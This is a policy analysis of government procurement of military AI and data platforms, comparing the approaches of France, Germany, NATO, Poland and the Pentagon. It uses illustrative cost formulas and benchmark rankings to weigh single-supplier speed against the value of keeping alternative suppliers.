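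Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement lasts three years and that Mistral's models can run on the ministry's premises or in a private cloud. The announcements mentioned no price, competition terms or exit terms. France has less to fear than Britain from a supplier's sudden withdrawal, because a model installed on its own machines would keep working. France would still lose updates, and it has not named another developer that could supply them.

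Airbus (2025) announced a framework contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to the French forces' weapons, information and communication systems, including information systems that Airbus itself had delivered. The original manufacturer can do this most easily because it already knows the equipment, but the ministry then depends on that manufacturer to install any new model. Airbus would then have roughly the same role in France as Palantir has at the Pentagon. The contract's low ceiling suggests that France is still at an early stage of this work.

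France is working with several suppliers to develop Arcadia, a platform for the layer that Maven occupies. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French defence procurement agency, told Reuters that the agency planned to award at least some of the contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. Arcadia could give France competition between suppliers inside a system that it controls, provided that the agency owns the connections between the parts. If a single French company owns them, France will still depend on one supplier, which is the problem it set out to avoid.

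### Germany and Helsing

Germany ran the broadest search. In September 2026 its armed forces were examining offers from 30 companies for software that analyses battlefield data, which they planned to introduce in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). By November they had a shortlist without Palantir. A person familiar with the shortlist told Reuters that none of the options would match Palantir, but they would be "good enough" and should provide about 80% of what the military needs within a year.

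That estimate comes from an anonymous source, and nobody has published a test that supports it. The missing 20% might be a few convenient features or the ability to combine data from several allies during a battle. Germany could find out by testing the shortlisted products and Maven in the same exercise.

Helsing, a German defence technology company, is one contender for this kind of work and unveiled an intelligence product called Clarity in November. InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026) reports that Helsing has offered to deliver a first version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to face Russia first. It also describes a Danish competitor, Systematic, whose SitaWare software the German military and parts of NATO already use. Germany therefore has some of what it needs for a second source, but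 no finished replacement for Maven. It has not yet awarded the main contract, so it can still ask for exit terms while several companies want the work.

Some German customers have gone further. Bech-Nielsen (2026), in *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare*, reported that North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest German state, was replacing Palantir's police software with a German company's. A police force can leave Palantir more easily because it doesn't need to exchange targets with NATO.

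### NATO and Poland

NATO bought Maven in 2025 and said it took only six months to go from setting out its requirements to acquiring the system. It did not disclose the price. EU procurement rules don't apply when an international organisation buys for its own purposes, and NATO has not published a competition for this purchase or its exit terms. In June 2026 the alliance declared Maven ready for regular use across its command structure. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, told Reuters he had yet to find anything else that combined such varied data as flexibly. He is an American general whose own military uses Maven, so a change would be especially awkward for him. However, nobody has publicly named a European product that does the same job at this scale.

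Palantir says nobody in the United States can switch off NATO's system remotely. Even if this is true, NATO still needs updates and engineers, and the US government could restrict both. The system would then get steadily worse rather than stop at once, which would give NATO months to find a replacement.

Poland signed its own contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System on 27 November 2026. Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026) reports a value of about $300 million over five years. Military counterintelligence vetted the contract. The defence minister said that the Polish armed forces alone would hold the keys, servers and information, and that the system would record every log-in. He also said that Poland had followed its public procurement law. That law permits some awards without competition, so his statement doesn't show whether other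 suppliers could bid.

NATO's choice makes Maven more attractive to each member and harder to leave. The British notice gives compatibility with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies as one reason for staying with the company, and every new customer strengthens that reason. Allies could weaken the effect by agreeing a common format for exchanging battlefield data, so that a German system and a Polish one could work together even if only one came from Palantir. Germany has already accepted part of this. According to its internal notes, reported by Politico and described in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026), whatever it builds must be able to share information with Arcadia.

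| Buyer and product | Value and length | Competition | Exit rights | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Palantir | £240.6m, 3 years | No | Not public | None ready |
| France, Mistral | Not disclosed, 3 years | None announced | Not public | None announced |
| Germany, battlefield data platform | Not yet awarded | Yes, without Palantir on the shortlist | Still open to negotiation | Rivals exist, none proven as a replacement for Maven |
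| NATO, Maven | Not disclosed | None announced | Not public | SitaWare for some functions |
| Poland, Maven | About $300m, 5 years | Unclear | Not public, though Poland holds the keys and servers | None announced |

### What each strategy gives up

Governments can combine these strategies, and most will have to.

| Strategy | Main gain | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Back one national supplier | No foreign government can withdraw it | Bargaining power, and often some quality |
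| Mix several foreign suppliers | Better products and a choice of companies | Protection from a decision in Washington |
| Run open-weight models on government hardware | A copy that nobody can take back | The newest models and the developer's support |
| Buy jointly with allies | Shared costs and a larger order | Speed, and sole control over requirements |

A national supplier knows that its government has no alternative. Ministers may also find it politically impossible to let the company fail after presenting it as a matter of sovereignty. France could keep some pressure on Mistral by testing its models regularly against American ones and publishing how far behind they are.

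Buying from a national supplier does not remove every foreign dependence. Mistral trains its models on American chips. If it lost access to new chips, its existing models would still work, but a long interruption would delay the next one.

A country can combine American suppliers with suppliers from elsewhere. Britain could use an American model for most work and keep one from the French company Mistral as a backup, since the American and French governments are unlikely to cut Britain off at the same time. For a country with no developer of its own, this may be the cheapest way to avoid depending on a single foreign government. France's position is different because Mistral is its national champion.

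A country without its own AI developer can still run an independent copy of an open-weight model, but the best of these models are Chinese. A US ally could run one on a network with no connection to China, so the Chinese government couldn't switch it off or read the questions. It would be harder to rule out hidden behaviour introduced in training, and few defence ministries are likely to accept that risk for classified work. Most of the other open-weight models come from American companies and Mistral.

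Joint purchasing is the strongest option economically but the hardest politically. The notes that Politico obtained show that the German government feared Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, and the EU has refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. The Netherlands may be a more willing partner. It wants to replace its Palantir software within two years and expects to need a combination of Dutch and other European companies. Derk Boswijk, its arms procurement minister, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge but that it is "very fragmented".

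The EU's €150 billion SAFE programme offers loans for joint defence purchases. For AI and some other sensitive products, the contractor must be able to change the design without restrictions from a country outside the programme. This condition addresses control more directly than a rule about where a company is headquartered. It would exclude many products built around an American model.

In the earlier insurance example, a standby that cost one government $40 million a year was worth buying if the chance of losing the main supplier was above 12%. If five governments split that cost and each spent $5 million more on its own connections, each would pay $13 million, and the threshold would fall to about 4%.

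If OpenAI had a technical failure in one country, that country could use all of the shared standby capacity. But if the US government cut off all five countries, they would all need that capacity on the same day. So they can share the cost of approving and testing a model, but each needs enough computing capacity for its own urgent work.

### When a weaker system is good enough

How much quality a government should give up for control depends on whether it wants the national system as a backup or for everyday use.

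Suppose an American backup and a national one cost the same and take equally long to switch on. The national system can do a fraction q of the work. Of all the ways the government might lose its main American supplier, a fraction c would remove the American backup too. The national system is the better backup if

q > 1 − c

If the German estimate of 80% is right, q is 0.8, and the national system is better whenever more than a fifth of the risk comes from Washington. After the past two years, a European government could easily believe that this much does. A system that did half the work would be better only if more than half the risk came from Washington.

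The national system is much harder to justify for everyday use, because its weaker performance costs the government money every day. In the earlier example, a day without any model cost $2 million, so a national system that does 80% of the work loses $400,000 a day, or $146 million a year. With a 12% yearly chance of losing the American supplier and 180 days to replace it, the expected loss from relying on that supplier is about $43 million a year. On these figures, the government should use the American system and keep the national one as a backup.

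The comparison changes if the cut-off would come when the ally most needed the system. The US government might have little reason to withdraw a service from an ally in quiet times, but more reason during a crisis in which the two governments disagreed. If a day without the system during such a crisis did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a day without it in ordinary times, the ally would do better to use its weaker national system every day, assuming that it could afford no backup at all.

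A government near Russia may choose differently from one far away. Poland's choice of Maven is reasonable because it might fight a war in which it needed the best available system and expected Washington to be on its side. Poland would be safer if it also spent a small part of the $300 million on keeping a European system connected to the same data.

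## Speed now against choice later

Bringing in a second supplier takes time, and until one is ready an agency must either rely on a single model or wait. The Pentagon's written policy strongly favours speed, although it also calls for competition.

### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a coordinated agenda for adopting AI at "wartime speed". In one of them, the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told officials that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

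The strategy turned this into targets. Seven flagship projects had six months to give users a first demonstration, and their leaders had to report monthly on how quickly they were deploying AI. A new Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute. Suppliers would have to get their latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and officials were to treat this as a main criterion when buying models.

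The argument for speed is strongest in wartime, because a better system that arrives next year cannot help in a battle this week. The military seems to have accepted this argument in practice, since it kept using Claude for operations against Iran after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk.

One model connected to an analyst's data can also be more useful than four that aren't. Few engineers have the clearances for this work, so connecting a second model takes time they could use to improve the first.

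Starting early also teaches people skills they can use with any model. One official told Vincent that staff must run a document through AI at least once before bringing it to a meeting, partly "to force that learning". A first supplier can also make entry easier for others. Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's arrival on classified networks "paved the way" for the companies that followed.

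### How early use entrenches a supplier

Much of what an agency gains from early use is tied to the first supplier. By 1 May 2026, staff had entered tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to a Pentagon announcement reported by DefenseScoop. Gemini was the only model available at the time. The first supplier also gains trained users and approvals it can reuse.

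The January strategy could strengthen this effect. Hegseth wrote that future funding should depend mainly on measures of use and mission impact. That is sensible for dropping tools nobody wants, but a model with a nine-month head start will have more users than a newcomer, even if the newcomer is better.

The 30-day rule could also favour the current supplier, because a developer with an approved installation can deliver an update much faster than one waiting for its first approval. Because the rule measures a model's age rather than its quality, a buyer tied to a developer that had fallen behind could follow it and still have an inferior model.

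In the strategy, Hegseth told programme managers to require modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. If they enforce this, the first supplier will be much easier to replace. But he set no deadline for it, though he gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts.

### When waiting pays

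A two-period calculation shows what would have to be true for an agency to be better off waiting. The numbers are purely illustrative.

In the first period, the agency can use one supplier's model immediately or wait d months for a system that runs several. If the model is worth v a month, waiting loses v·d. The second period lasts H months. There is a chance θ that a rival overtakes the first supplier, and the rival's advantage is then worth Δ a month to an agency that can use it. Waiting pays if

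θ·Δ·H > v·d

Suppose v is $10 million, d is 6, θ is 0.5, Δ is $3 million and H is 36. Waiting would lose $60 million and choice would gain $54 million, so the agency should start with one supplier, though the difference is only $6 million. Waiting would be worthwhile if the delay were shorter than 5.4 months.

The next table gives the longest delay worth accepting, in months, for other values of θ and v.

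| Chance that a rival overtakes (θ) | v = $5m a month | v = $10m a month | v = $30m a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 3.2 |

The last column comes closest to wartime conditions, when a working model is worth much more. Even if a rival is almost certain to overtake, an agency at war shouldn't wait much more than three months.

The formula assumes that an agency that starts with one supplier can never leave. If it could switch for $40 million, having its supplier overtaken would cost it $40 million instead of $108 million (36 months at $3 million a month), and choice would be worth only $20 million. So portability weakens the case for waiting. An agency that owns its prompts and tests can start with one supplier at much less risk than one that doesn't.

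### How often the lead changes

Public benchmarks give some idea of θ. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on an Intelligence Index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *State of AI* ranked an OpenAI model first at the beginning and end of 2025, but its *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put Google first in November.

The lead changed more often in 2026. In January, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another. Anthropic took first place in February (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and Google passed it two weeks later (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, 2026). In October, Anthropic was first when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index. The next day, Artificial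 Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced that Google had overtaken it.

| Date | Company in first place | Lead over the next company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google | 3 points |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | 1 point |
| Early February 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | 4 points |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | About 5 points |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Tied |
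| 27 October 2026 | Anthropic | 1 point |
| 28 October 2026 | Google | 1 point |
| 17 November 2026 | Anthropic | 3 points |

*Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times, so a score from one date can't be compared with a score from another.*

First place therefore passed to a different company at least six times in a year. Some of these changes mattered little to buyers. The Google model that led in October, for example, was available only to selected users and stayed in first place for less than three weeks.

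The index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, gives very different results. Seventeen models led it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. But a company often replaces its own model at the top. By Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI had the top model for all but 23 days between 10 June 2025 and June 2026. An agency tied to OpenAI would have missed very little that year if it had kept installing the new versions.

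Some of the differences in Epoch AI's scores are smaller than their margin of error. Rankings also depend on the choice of tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI's scores put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis (2026) had Fable 5 about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that excludes government work by design. None of these rankings measures performance on classified tasks.

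An agency that chooses between two evenly matched developers, without knowing which will do better, should expect to be behind about half the time, or about two-thirds of the time if there are three developers. So 0.5 is a reasonable guess for θ, but judging by Epoch AI's scores, it could be below 0.1 for an agency that happens to choose well.

### The best model and the excluded supplier

In November 2026 Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded as a supplier, had the top-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, three points behind (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

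The quality the Pentagon gives up by excluding Anthropic has varied. The best model from any other company was about five points behind Anthropic's best in June, level with it in September, and ahead of it at the end of October. Among the developers the Pentagon can still use, the lead has kept switching between OpenAI and Google. The exclusion has therefore lowered the best quality available to the Pentagon in some months, but the Pentagon still benefits from having a choice.

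A lead on the index is also a poor measure of Δ. Claude Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per test task at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Neon scored four points lower but took about 21 minutes and cost $6.44 per task. A researcher might want Fable 5.2, while an officer with half an hour to decide would be better off with Neon. Having a choice of models helps both, whichever model ranks first.

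### Was relying on one model a mistake?

Michael called the reliance on one model a mistake and asked what would have happened if that model had been "Gemini or some other model that hadn't kept up with the frontier".

Something close to this happened to Google. It had the top model in February 2026, then released no new model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months. By 30 September, its February model scored 30 on the index, against 53 for the best models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its best Flash model scored 41. For most of those months, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered only Gemini.

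His argument is therefore sound, even though he had an interest in making the move off Claude look like good policy. He was also admitting a failure by his own department, which makes the remark more believable. But he exaggerated when he said the leader changes every month and "maybe every week".

Starting with one model was probably reasonable, because when Claude met the requirements for classified work in late 2024, the alternative was to have no frontier model for that work. The mistake was going more than a year without getting a second one ready. Michael's argument also counts against excluding Anthropic, because a buyer that wants whichever model is best this month loses something by ruling out a developer whose models are often the best.

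### One supplier now, others by a fixed date

A staged award avoids most of the delay. The agency gives the first supplier work immediately and announces the month when others can start taking orders. It begins the other suppliers' security approval and integration on the same day, so they get ready while people are using the first model.

The next table extends the earlier example by including the cost of bringing in a second supplier, assumed to be $15 million, which the simple formula left out. The value of having a model is counted only for the first six months, because every option includes at least one model after that.

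| Option | Early use | Gain from choice | Cost of second supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier throughout | $60m | $0 | $0 | $60m |
| Wait six months for two | $0 | $54m | $15m | $39m |
| Staged, second supplier ready in month 6 | $60m | $54m | $15m | $99m |
| Staged, but half the gain is lost because users don't move | $60m | $27m | $15m | $72m |
| The same, with the second supplier a year late | $60m | $18m | $15m | $63m |
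| Staged, but the second supplier is never usable | $60m | $0 | $15m | $45m |

In every row, the staged award is better than waiting, even if the second supplier never arrives. It is also better than keeping one supplier if the second becomes usable reasonably soon. If half the gain is lost because users don't move, the staged award is worse than keeping one supplier when the delay exceeds 16 months.

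GenAI.mil was in effect a staged award with no date set for adding suppliers. Officials promised more models when they opened the portal with Gemini, but users waited almost nine months for them. Letting another company compete is not enough to give the buyer a usable alternative. Blue Origin became eligible for the Space Force's launch contracts well before it had a certified rocket.

A deadline for the second supplier therefore needs a consequence if it is missed. Cutting off the first supplier would punish users for a delay that the Pentagon may have caused. A milder rule would let existing users continue but stop the agency from moving new kinds of work to the first supplier until a second is ready. Offices that wanted to expand their use would then have a reason to press for the second supplier's approval.

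### Expiry dates

Congress or the Pentagon could set an expiry date on every sole-source award for AI. This would stop a temporary choice from becoming permanent, but a short contract also gives the supplier less time to recover its costs. A developer that spends $10 million to enter the market and keeps 20 cents of each dollar of orders needs about $1.4 million of orders a month to break even in three years. To break even in one year, it needs about $4.2 million a month, so it may raise its price or decide not to enter.

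It would be better to keep the contract and let its exclusivity expire after a year. The first supplier could then continue its existing work but would have to compete for anything new.

If this rule had applied to Claude from late 2024, its exclusivity would have ended in late 2025, before the break with Anthropic. The benefit would have depended on how quickly the Pentagon could approve another model. If approval took three months, a second model could have been running well before February 2026, but if it took 18 months or more, the model would have arrived in mid-2026 at the earliest, too late to help. An expiry date is therefore useful only if someone starts preparing a replacement early. Britain's agreement with Palantir has an end date, but the government has announced no competition to replace it.

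### A reserved share of the budget

The Pentagon could also reserve part of its AI budget for second sources. In the earlier example, the better model was worth an extra $3 million a month across all the agency's work. If the agency sent 10% of that work to the weaker model, it would lose about $300,000 a month, or less if it chose tasks the weaker model does well.

The main danger is that a guaranteed share encourages high bids, as it may have done in the missile purchases that Anton and colleagues studied. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by reserving the money for second sources without promising it to a particular company, and letting several developers compete for it. It should spend the money first on approval, integration and trials, which a newcomer needs before it can win ordinary orders.

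The rule would also need a strict definition of a second source, so that an office couldn't comply by buying ChatGPT through two different clouds. The Pentagon should not judge a newcomer by its number of users in the first year, because the newcomer could then lose its funding under the January strategy's funding rule before it had a fair chance.

A reserved share suits a large, lasting service better than a small experiment. An office that spends $200,000 a year on AI would have only $20,000 for a second supplier, which is too little to get a model approved. Several small offices could pool their shares.

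### Emergency waivers

Both rules need an exception for war and for the sudden loss of a supplier. An official should be able to use the only model that is ready without first proving that there is no alternative. But a waiver without an end date would let an emergency award become permanent.

A waiver could last 90 days and apply only to a named mission. To renew it, the office would have to list what it had done since the last waiver to prepare a second supplier, and get approval from a more senior official each time. Four short reports a year would be a small burden even during a long war. The main risk is that senior officials would sign the reports without reading them, so after the third renewal the Pentagon should also have to justify the waiver to Congress.

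The waiver should cover only the duties that cause delay. An office in a hurry may not have time to run a competition, but it can still keep copies of its prompts and record which model answered each question.

These rules would probably have to be in a statute. Under the January strategy, the Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own requirements, which would include a rule on second suppliers, but it can't waive an act of Congress. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for Pentagon programme managers, similarly distinguishes Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days from the binding requirements in the 2026 defence policy law. A programme manager under pressure to meet the 30-day target is unlikely to spend time on a second supplier unless the law requires it.
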